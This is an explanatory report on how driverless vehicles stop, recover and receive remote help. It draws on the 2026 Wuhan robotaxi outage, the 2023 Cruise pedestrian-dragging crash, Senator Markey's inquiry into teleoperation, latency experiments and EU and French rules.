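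Police officers and firefighters usually arrive after the vehicle has stopped, and they mainly need it to stay put. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes a test for automated valet parking, where a car drives itself around a car park at no more than 30 km/h. In the test, someone outside the moving vehicle overrides or deactivates the system. Few people could operate an external control on a car travelling at 65 mph.

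The vehicle can also trigger a stop itself. In a common design, a separate monitoring computer checks for a regular signal from the main one. If the signal stops, the monitor takes over and follows a short stopping path that the main computer prepared while it was still working. The valet-parking rules require the vehicle to transition immediately to a minimal risk condition when the system detects misuse or damage. To avoid needless stops, they also allow the car to continue after a positioning error briefly makes it appear to have left its permitted area, once it has confirmed where it is.

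### False and malicious presses

A child can press a stop button by accident, and a drunk passenger can press it for fun. Designers could require a second press to confirm, but that conflicts with the factory rule that one action should be enough. A vehicle moving at 65 mph would also travel 87 m during a three-second confirmation.

It helps more to limit the harm a mistaken press can do. If the car responds by pulling over somewhere sensible, a mistaken press delays the trip by a minute or two, whereas hard braking would endanger the traffic behind every time. For the same reason, a button for stopping in the lane should probably start with gentle braking unless the sensors detect something ahead.

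European railways have a compromise that might suit robotaxis. If a passenger pulls the alarm as a train leaves a platform, the train brakes immediately. Once the train is further along the line, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm and can then choose a better place to stop, such as beyond a tunnel. If the driver doesn't respond, the train brakes anyway. Remote staff could similarly choose where a robotaxi stops, but they shouldn't be able to refuse the stop, because the passenger may have noticed something they can't see on their screens.

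Malicious presses are harder to prevent, though the company can usually find out who booked the ride. A stop button gives a troublemaker little extra power in city traffic, where anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, but much more on a fast road. The EU's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to describe how they protect the controls for occupants and operators against simple unauthorised use. Forged stop commands sent over a network are a separate problem, because one attacker could send them to many vehicles.

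### "When in doubt, stop"

The argument for stopping an automated vehicle when almost any problem arises is that a stationary car can't run anyone over and people have time to work out what is wrong. This argument depends on the vehicle being able to carry out a stop, being safe once it has stopped, and any further movement being worse.

Cars can usually stop in an emergency because they have more than one way to brake. But researchers who hacked a Jeep in 2015 disabled its brakes in a car park, and a stop command from a distant control room has no effect if the link is down. More often, the car can stop but can't reach the place where it should stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, gives the example of a car that loses important sensors when it hits a deer. It can still brake and steer, but it can no longer tell whether the way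 to the shoulder is clear.

### The Wuhan outage

An outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 called into question the assumption that a stopped car is safe. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides.

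The doors opened, but several passengers were too frightened of the traffic to get out. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger named Lu, whose car stopped on the Third Ring Road as large trucks sped past. The system disconnected his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. He eventually got through on another hotline, waited almost an hour for a specialist who never came, and called the police, who reached him at about 11 p.m. Another passenger, Zhou, said that her car had warned of a problem and told her not to open the door, then stopped after more than ten minutes. She waited an hour and a half until traffic police who were passing rescued her, and the company still charged her the full fare.

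By contrast, when staff failed to arrive within the five minutes promised on the screen, the passenger in AP's report pressed the SOS button and got through. The person who answered said help was on its way, but the passenger got out without waiting.

Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The lack of injuries was therefore partly luck. For passengers on the ring road, the stop, which lasted up to two hours, replaced whatever danger the fault had posed with the danger of being hit from behind.

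Police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which explains very little. An automated message in Lu's car cited a "network issue". Industry analysts suggested to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) that a fault in cloud communication or software had triggered a "safe stop" mechanism, whose designers may not have considered what would happen if a large part of the fleet used it at once. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that losing contact with the cloud triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, but it cites no investigation. As of 24 July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

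A lost connection is a plausible explanation. More than 100 cars are unlikely to develop separate mechanical faults on the same evening, so the cause was probably something they shared. If they lost their connection, the cars may have done what their designers intended. But their brakes, steering and cameras would still have worked, and a car in that state should be able to drive to the next exit instead of stopping in the middle lane.

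### What China changed

Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan. In April, the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their programmes, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Authorities also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could keep running their existing cars outside Wuhan, but couldn't enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities.

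The national review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents have posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers.

On 30 July China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, so it wasn't simply a reaction to Wuhan, but the draft submitted for approval in June does address the suspected cause of the incident there. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the draft requires an ADS to carry out a reasonable strategy with its on-board systems when communication is unstable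 or remote assistance fails. The final standard is also meant to ensure that an ADS drives at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on NewlyPossible.org.

Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. Such a rule would have greatly shortened the wait for Lu and Zhou. However, Waymo's backlog of requests during the San Francisco power outage suggests that a company that can meet the limit when one car breaks down might not meet it when a hundred do so at once.

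### The Cruise crash and moving again

The cars that stopped on the ring road in Wuhan would have been safer a few hundred metres further on, which seems to weaken the premise that moving further is worse than stopping. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why people believe that premise.

A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*) and reached about 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

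Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of where the woman was. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is a sensible response to that kind of collision. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stationary after a similar crash.

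The second movement also did lasting damage to Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and alleged that, at their first meeting, Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise denied this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The robotaxi had made the equivalent of a category 2 stop on a factory machine. It stayed powered and needed no reset, so one misclassification was enough to set it moving. An emergency stop under ISO 13850 would have kept it stationary until a person intervened.

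The two incidents seem to support opposite rules because they involved different kinds of uncertainty. In San Francisco, the software was wrong about what was touching the car, and any movement could injure someone. In Wuhan, if the connection was the problem, the cars had lost something they didn't need for the next few hundred metres. A car should stop when it is unclear what it might hit, but if only the connection to a remote server is in doubt, it should keep driving until it reaches a safe place. When both are in doubt, the car should stay where it is, because a crash from behind is only possible, whereas driving over a trapped person would almost certainly injure them.

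Rules differ on who must act before a stopped vehicle can move again. UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to stay stationary until the driver gives a manual input. The valet-parking rules let a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition if a driver takes over in manual mode. The EU's 2022 regulation is more permissive. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, an on-board or remote operator may ask the stationary vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

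That permission would be useful on a ring road or a railway crossing, and it requires a person to approve the restart. It might not have protected the woman in San Francisco. Six kilometres per hour is about half the speed the Cruise car reached but still fast enough to drag someone, and a remote operator whose cameras don't show the space beneath the car might approve the movement. After any contact with a person, it would be safer for someone at the scene to look under the car before it moves. The lane would stay blocked until somebody arrived, which is easier to accept if staff have to set out within 15 minutes.

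### A minimum standard for the minimal risk condition

J3016 from SAE International requires a minimal risk condition to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It notes that at Levels 4 and 5 the characteristics "will vary according to the type and extent of the system failure", as well as with the conditions the feature was designed for and the situation at the time. Neither J3016 nor the EU's similar 2022 definition sets a minimum requirement for where the vehicle stops, so the maker of a robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a fast road could say that it has reached a minimal risk condition.

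Smith has argued since 2022 for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions. The proposal distinguishes an "attainable" condition from an "expected" one. The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can achieve now, given everything that has gone wrong, including failures of the ADS. The expected condition is what a working ADS could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. Smith would define it as a stop outside any active lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

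| Situation | Attainable | Expected | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A collision with a deer disables the sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

The car with the broken sensors should still stop in its lane, because that is the best it can do. Smith argues that its makers shouldn't be able to count this as a success. Otherwise, a system with no backup power supply, for instance, would face a lower standard than one with a backup, because it can do less when the main supply fails.

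Smith also argues that without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. If the condition is whatever the system achieves, any system that can stop meets the Level 4 requirement of reaching it without a person's help. A Level 3 car that halts in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would then count as Level 4. Smith applied this argument to Waymo in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the San Francisco outage, saying that a car is arguably Level 3 if it merely pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver wouldn't.

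One argument for a flexible definition is that roads and failures vary. A long bridge may have no shoulder, and the shoulder of a motorway may be a worse place to stop than a quiet residential street. A note to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a British definition, says the form of the condition depends heavily on the conditions the system is designed for. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) likewise made the appropriate behaviour depend on the vehicle and its surroundings. Developers can also track the harm from bad stopping places without a fixed definition. Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* lists "impeded progress" among 12 criteria for deciding whether a system is ready, separately from the predicted risk of collisions.

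The Cruise crash raises the stronger objection that a rule rewarding getting out of the lane might encourage designers to make damaged cars move when they should stay still. Smith's proposal can largely answer this because it applies to the outcome, not to the car's decision at the time. If moving isn't safe, the car should stop in its lane and its makers should accept that the ADS fell short. But designers would still have some incentive to make the car move if regulators or customers punished every such stop as a failure.

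Smith also concedes that it can be hard to tell where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. When a brake actuator fails and the car stops in its lane, the stop is excusable if the actuator belongs to the rest of the vehicle, but counts as a failure if the actuator belongs to the ADS. A robotaxi designed from scratch around automation may have no natural dividing line. But J3016 already depends on this line elsewhere, and the hardest cases for the definition aren't the common ones. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection, the vehicles and roads were otherwise fit for use, and Smith's test would class the stops in the middle lane as failures unless the cars had nowhere better to go.

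A minimum standard therefore seems right for judging systems afterwards and for deciding what their makers may promise. But when a car has to stop, it still needs to be allowed to make the least bad stop available, even if that stop falls below the standard.

Drafters have been moving away from the word "minimal". The version of J3016 that SAE International shares with the standards body ISO is due for revision, and Smith expects, with regret, that "minimal risk condition" will become "mitigated risk condition". In ordinary English the new term is weaker, since a stop in a fast lane can mitigate a risk without coming close to minimising it. Proposed edits to the UN's draft regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in May 2026, also use "mitigated". During the same round of talks, experts recommended deleting an explanation of how different types of vehicle would reach this condition, because they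 hadn't fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026).

The missing definition also affects what regulators find out. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), submitted to the UN group that April, pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a minimal risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place. The draft didn't define an unsafe place. Under that wording, a manufacturer could treat a robotaxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road as a successful fallback and not report it.

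## Remote assistance and remote driving

A robotaxi that has stopped in a bad place may need an employee in another city to get it moving again. The employee might answer a question about what the cameras show (remote assistance) or drive the car with a steering wheel and pedals (remote driving). People call both "teleoperation". Much of what the public knows about American practice comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

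### Five kinds of remote intervention

| Intervention | What the person decides | What the vehicle decides or can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A fact, such as whether a light is red | Whether to act on the answer, though it may be unable to check it |
| Suggesting a path | Which way to go round an obstacle | It can reject, change or delay the path |
| Ordering a stop | That the vehicle should stop | Where to stop and how hard to brake |
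| Moving a stopped vehicle | When to move, and roughly where | It can refuse if its limits on speed or connection quality aren't met |
| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration | Very little, apart from enforcing a speed limit or stopping if the link fails |

Some questions sent to remote assistants have nothing to do with driving, such as whether a car is empty or clean. The answers to others determine what the car does next. If the ADS can't identify the colour of a traffic light and requests help to determine whether it is red, it can ignore the answer but has little basis for doing so.

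A suggested path is easier to check because the vehicle's sensors can detect anything in the way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car held back from a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. At May Mobility, a robotaxi company in Michigan, however, remote staff can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The ADS can reject or delay such a manoeuvre, but it wouldn't try one without approval.

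A vehicle should have less discretion over a stop order than over a suggestion. Staff at Motional, another robotaxi company, can direct a vehicle to stop at an emergency scene, and the ADS carries out the stop. The vehicle should be able to choose a sensible place to stop, but if it could also reject the order, staff could not rely on the order to stop a runaway vehicle.

Moving a stopped vehicle is on the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. A Waymo tool lets an employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward with its wheels at a fixed angle. The employee chooses when the car moves and which way it points but doesn't steer continuously. In full remote driving, the person steers throughout, as Vay's drivers do in Las Vegas. If the car has no automated driving system, only the human driver is there to notice a bad decision.

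### What the companies say they do

Waymo's agents don't continuously monitor any vehicle, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). When the ADS sends a request, an agent with the right certification answers it, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves most requests before anyone answers, and that it sometimes sends one even when it could confidently proceed.

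As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October and that the company planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, there would now be about 57 vehicles per agent. Keeping the February ratio with 20,000 vehicles would take about 470 agents, although Waymo expects each car to need help less often as the software improves.

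These ratios describe people who answer questions, so they aren't comparable with plans for one person to watch many vehicles. The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* warns that some commercial models have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. It argues that this job differs fundamentally from driving inside the vehicle, with fragmented attention and less chance of stepping in on time. An agent who handles one request at a time avoids some of these problems.

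The disadvantage is that the car has to detect that it needs help. A runaway vehicle won't send a request if its software detects no problem. Tesla's remote staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request from the ADS or a passenger. Zoox's remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. Passengers, police and other drivers may therefore be the first to notice a runaway, and they need a quick way to tell the company.

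For harder problems, Waymo has an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States. Its members deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. Only they can use the tool for moving a stopped car. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

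Tesla allows its staff to do more. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route, unlock its doors and reboot its systems. Tesla's letter also describes direct control as a last resort for a car in a compromising position. The company says this can avoid the wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach the car. Staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere the letter says direct control has to start from a standstill. The car then won't exceed 10 mph. It also checks its own condition and the quality of the connection before it accepts a command.

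The other five companies told Markey that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles. Aurora said its trucks should pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers a request, and Motional said its cars make a controlled stop if the connection fails during a request. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without remote help until they find an appropriate place to pull over, which the robotaxis in Wuhan apparently failed to do.

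Working conditions for remote staff differ widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. Shifts at May Mobility last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Most of the seven companies employ remote staff only in the United States, but about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate this (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some competitors now advertise where their staff are, as the trucking company Bot Auto did in August (Guthrie, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026).

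### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered how often staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how the companies secure the connection and how long signals take to travel. Markey's office asked follow-up questions and published the results on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report relies on the companies' own accounts, with no inspections or measurements.

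All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that one can learn little about the ADS from the number of requests, because most need no answer. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan.

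Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars request help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. In February, Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour of an agent's time. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) recall in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* that Cruise once confirmed its cars needed human help about every four to five miles. At that rate, Waymo's agents would each have had between 42 and 53 seconds per request. They would have been extremely busy, but the staffing figures can't rule this out if most requests take only seconds. The figures also don't suggest that Waymo's rate is that high.

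Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These percentages are not intervention rates, because they don't measure how many requests the cars make in total.

Publishing the number of requests could also create pressure to reduce it, which Koopman warns would make cars less likely to ask when they should. It would be more useful to know how often an answer changed what the car did, and how often that answer was wrong.

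The investigation did obtain some figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not published |
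| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Refused | Refused |

The figures aren't fully comparable. Waymo gave medians, for instance, which don't show how slow the slowest connections were. Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than the network route, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the higher figure for staff abroad undermined this claim. Light takes about 60 ms to travel 12,000 km through optical fibre, so distance could account for more than half of the extra 100 ms, though its effect within the United States is small.

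The office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that the companies were setting their own safety thresholds. No federal standard limits latency for remote assistance, and the office acknowledged that no research has identified a dangerous level. In February, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, according to an earlier letter from the office. In a 2026 press release, the office said that Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and was preparing legislation on latency, qualifications, location and reporting.

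### How far a car travels during the delay

For a remote driver, the video and command delays add up. If Waymo's one-way figures apply in both directions, a round trip takes about 300 ms for staff in the United States and 500 ms for staff abroad. At 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, a car travels 3.4 m in 300 ms and 5.6 m in 500 ms.

The person also needs time to react. The lower of Kosovicheva and colleagues' figures is 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels another 17 m. The next table adds this reaction time to the longer round trip and assumes that the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

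| Speed | Round trip of 300 ms | Round trip of 500 ms | 500 ms plus reaction | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 5.6 m | 22 m | 31 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 9 m | 10 m |
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |

At 25 mph, cutting the round-trip delay from 500 to 300 ms would shorten the 31 m stopping distance by only 2.2 m. Slowing to 10 mph would shorten it by 21 m, so Tesla's speed cap protects people far more than a faster connection would. But a car at 10 mph still needs about 10 m to stop on these assumptions, which is too far if a child steps out just in front of it. The car's own emergency braking should therefore stay on while a person is driving it remotely.

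The 1.5 seconds is also for a person who is already driving and knows what is around the car. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, suggests that someone who joins in the middle of a dangerous situation may need 45 seconds or a minute, and that a remote person may need longer because they can't feel the road or tell where sounds come from. These times are a judgement, not an experimental result. At 25 mph, a car would travel about 500 m in 45 seconds.

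Latency matters much less when someone advises a stopped car. The car doesn't move during the delay, and Waymo's agents take seconds to respond, so another 200 ms hardly changes the wait. When the car moves, the ADS checks the path with its current sensor data, so it can detect a pedestrian who walked into the path too recently to appear in the agent's video.

The information can still go out of date. A light that was green when the agent looked may have turned red by the time the car acts. The delay comes more from the agent's thinking time than from the network. An answer about something as changeable as a traffic light should expire after a few seconds, or sooner if the scene changes. May Mobility says its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

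Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote assistance because the driver has to correct the car continuously. Suppose the car drifts left and the driver steers right. The screen shows no effect for the next 300 ms, so the driver may steer further right. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the driver has already sent the second, and the car swings too far. Some drivers make a small correction and wait to see its effect. This "move and wait" strategy works in a car park but not in moving traffic.

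Drivers can learn to allow for a steady delay, but a changing delay is harder to allow for. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research showing that small, stable delays are easier to tolerate than highly variable ones. A median doesn't show how much latency varies, so a company that publishes only that figure leaves out much of what a remote driver would need to know.

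### Experiments with remote drivers

Markey's office cited a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues for its claim that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office's February letter had said only that such a delay can reduce driving performance. The paper was a useful early warning about remote driving, but it didn't establish a latency at which remote driving becomes dangerous, and it didn't cover advice to a vehicle that drives itself.

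More recently, Musicant and colleagues tested shorter delays. They had 29 students, with an average age of 25, drive through a simulated city using a wheel, pedals and three screens. The students had to overtake, choose gaps in traffic, and respond to pedestrians and traffic lights. Each drove with a 50 ms delay, with a 150 ms delay, and with a 150 ms delay plus a "predictive display", which drew the car's estimated present position on the screen.

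Musicant and colleagues expected the longer delay to worsen driving, but found no significant difference in performance or in how demanding the students rated the task. Steering and braking were slightly sharper at 150 ms, though this could have been chance. The predictive display didn't help, probably because the delay had barely affected driving. With only 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in crashes, which are rare even in a simulator.

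The experiment's 150 ms also represents a complete round trip, because the simulator put the whole delay between the driver's command and the car's response. Waymo's 150 ms is for one direction only. The experiment therefore suggests that people can cope with a delay half as long as the round trip Waymo's American staff would have if they drove remotely, and less than a third as long as the round trip from the Philippines.

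Delays on real networks can also be longer. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports that commands took about 100 ms to reach a vehicle over a wireless network and video took about 300 ms to come back, a round trip of about 400 ms before the researchers made the test harder. They then tested command delays of up to 500 ms, which would bring the total to about 800 ms.

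Longer delays have caused clear problems. An earlier experiment by Musicant and other colleagues found more sharp steering when the delay rose from 50 to 150 ms, and a bigger increase at 250 ms. It used a simulated road between cities, which may partly explain why 150 ms mattered there but not in the later experiment. In a simulation by Brudnak, a delay of 500 ms made drivers 30% slower and more than doubled how far they strayed from their path. A predictive display reduced this straying by 35%, so such displays seem to help when the delay is long enough to cause problems.

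Remote driving has difficulties besides latency. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) covers 183 interventions by safety drivers who sat in real vehicles while remote drivers controlled them. In 35 of these, the safety driver intervened because the remote driver braked too late for a traffic light or stop sign. Remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the 35. In 25 of those 27 cases, the remote driver had recognised the light or sign and called it out, but didn't brake well enough.

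In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of remote drivers described braking as challenging, more than any other task. They knew they had to stop but had trouble judging how hard the car was braking when they couldn't feel it, so a clearer picture or a better warning might not have helped. Beginners coped by braking early and driving more slowly. Those with more than 1,000 km of experience used an on-screen marker that showed where the car would stop, and one with more than 3,000 km called the skill "second nature".

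When a company keeps remote driving as a last resort, its staff get little practice on the job, and they would have to drive in unusual circumstances. Regular training and a very low speed limit can partly compensate. Many research participants are beginners too. Of the 18 people who drove full-size vehicles remotely round an obstacle course in *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 13 had little or no experience. Such experiments may underestimate how well a professional would drive, though a professional would also face traffic, which a closed course excludes.

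### Is remote assistance safety-critical?

The companies mainly argue that the ADS remains in control of the vehicle. Aurora cites guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, and Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against that guidance. Koopman disputes the guidance. The companies also say that a vehicle can reject dangerous advice, so a mistaken or slow answer shouldn't cause a crash. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on advice "that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

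Koopman cites a San Francisco case where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, leading to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that anyone whose input directly causes a crash was in some sense driving, and that all current remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. Markey's office makes a similar point, citing the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus.

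Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, objects to treating remote staff as a shameful secret. That objection seems right, because a car that asks for help when it is unsure behaves better than one that guesses. Koopman also thinks robotaxis will need people for years. Miller and Koopman disagree about how much responsibility comes with the help.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing who is driving with whether the remote person's answer is safety-critical. An ADS can do all the steering and braking while a person supplies the fact that determines whether the car stops at a junction. The companies can therefore be right about the first question and Koopman about the second.

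A car's ability to reject a remote assistant's answer protects people only if the car has another way to check that answer. It can check a suggested path, but it may not be able to check the colour of a traffic light. Traffic crossing the junction might give it a reason to stop, but the car in San Francisco went ahead anyway.

A sensible rule would be for the car to accept cautious answers more readily than permissive ones. If the remote agent says that a light is red, the car loses little by waiting, but if the agent says that it is green, the car could first check for supporting evidence, such as stationary cross traffic, or ask a second person. These checks would cause some delays, and a second opinion wouldn't help if both people misread the same poor image.

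Calling every assistant a driver goes too far, though. An assistant who identifies the colour of a traffic light doesn't need the fast connection or braking skill that a remote driver needs, and can't stop the car if a cyclist falls in front of it. Holding that person responsible for the whole drive would be unfair, as Koopman also accepts. It would be better to treat the assistant's answer as safety-critical and require suitable training, clear images, a record of what the assistant saw, and an investigation when an answer is wrong.

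### French and EU rules

European law is largely consistent with the companies' view of who is driving, but it still treats remote staff as part of the safety system. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, a remote intervention operator must not drive the vehicle, and the ADS must keep performing the driving task. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sets out these rules alongside the French ones and offers a non-binding interpretation.

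A French decree from 2021 lets an authorised remote person switch the system on or off, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, or instruct it to perform, change or interrupt one. The person can also change the route or the stops, and must hold a driving licence for that category of vehicle. By contrast, Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licences, although the vehicles operate in the United States. Markey's office criticised this arrangement.

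The ministry distinguishes an instruction from a direct command. The ADS has to carry out a remote person's instruction while keeping people safe, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre even if the instruction overrides what it had planned. Telling a vehicle to turn off to avoid a hazard therefore counts as remote intervention, not driving. Cancelling a stop because no passenger wants it is an ordinary business decision and counts as neither.

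If a remote person turns or zooms a camera that the ADS uses to drive, something may drop out of the ADS's view. The ministry suggests allowing such camera control only when the vehicle is stationary and the ADS is inactive, unless the remote person has a separate set of cameras.

Where a manufacturer relies on remote operators for safety, the EU regulation requires the vehicle to show them its surroundings and interior. Passengers must be able to call the operator, and the operator must be able to open powered doors. The vehicle records its requests and the operator's inputs. Even when the ADS does the driving, safety assessments must cover a lost connection, an absent operator, and an operator who makes a mistake or misunderstands the situation.

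The regulation lets a person drive the vehicle from outside in limited cases, such as after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The person drives at low speed with a handheld control, and must stay within 10 m of the vehicle and keep it in direct sight. They can see and hear the traffic without a video link, but they have to reach the vehicle first.

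## What an operator needs to know to check a driving decision

A remote assistant can check a vehicle's decision only if the screen shows enough to reveal a mistake. To validate a decision, the assistant compares the vehicle's plan, or its interpretation of the scene, with other evidence and rejects it if they don't match. In routine approval, the assistant clicks the same button but would have approved any proposal.

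Company records may not show whether a remote assistant checked a plan or approved it without checking, because both end in an approval. If an assistant approves 98% of safe plans and 98% of dangerous ones, the approvals don't help identify which plans are safe. Overall accuracy can still be high. When 99 plans in 100 are safe, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time and never catches an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends testing both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. A robotaxi company could do this by showing its staff recorded scenes, some with a dangerous plan, and counting how often they approve dangerous plans and reject safe ones.

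### Three levels of situation awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels in 1995: perception, comprehension and prediction. Each level depends on the one before. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, apply the model to remote staff. For a car that has stopped near a school bus, it might look like this:

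| Level | What the assistant needs to grasp | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The bus has stopped and its red lights are flashing | Clear camera views, the last several seconds of video, and the age of the newest image |
| Comprehend | Children are boarding, so traffic has to wait | What the vehicle thinks it has detected, how certain it is, and why it stopped |
| Predict | If the car moves off, a child may step in front of it | The path the car plans to take, and what it will do after each possible answer |

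An assistant needs to see recent history because they join in the middle of the scene. If they have just dealt with a car across town, they have not seen the bus ahead slow down and put its lights on, as a driver following it for the last minute would have. A single image can also make a flashing light look switched off, because the light is dark for part of each cycle. The assistant also needs to know how old the image is, because a frozen picture of a quiet street looks much like a live one.

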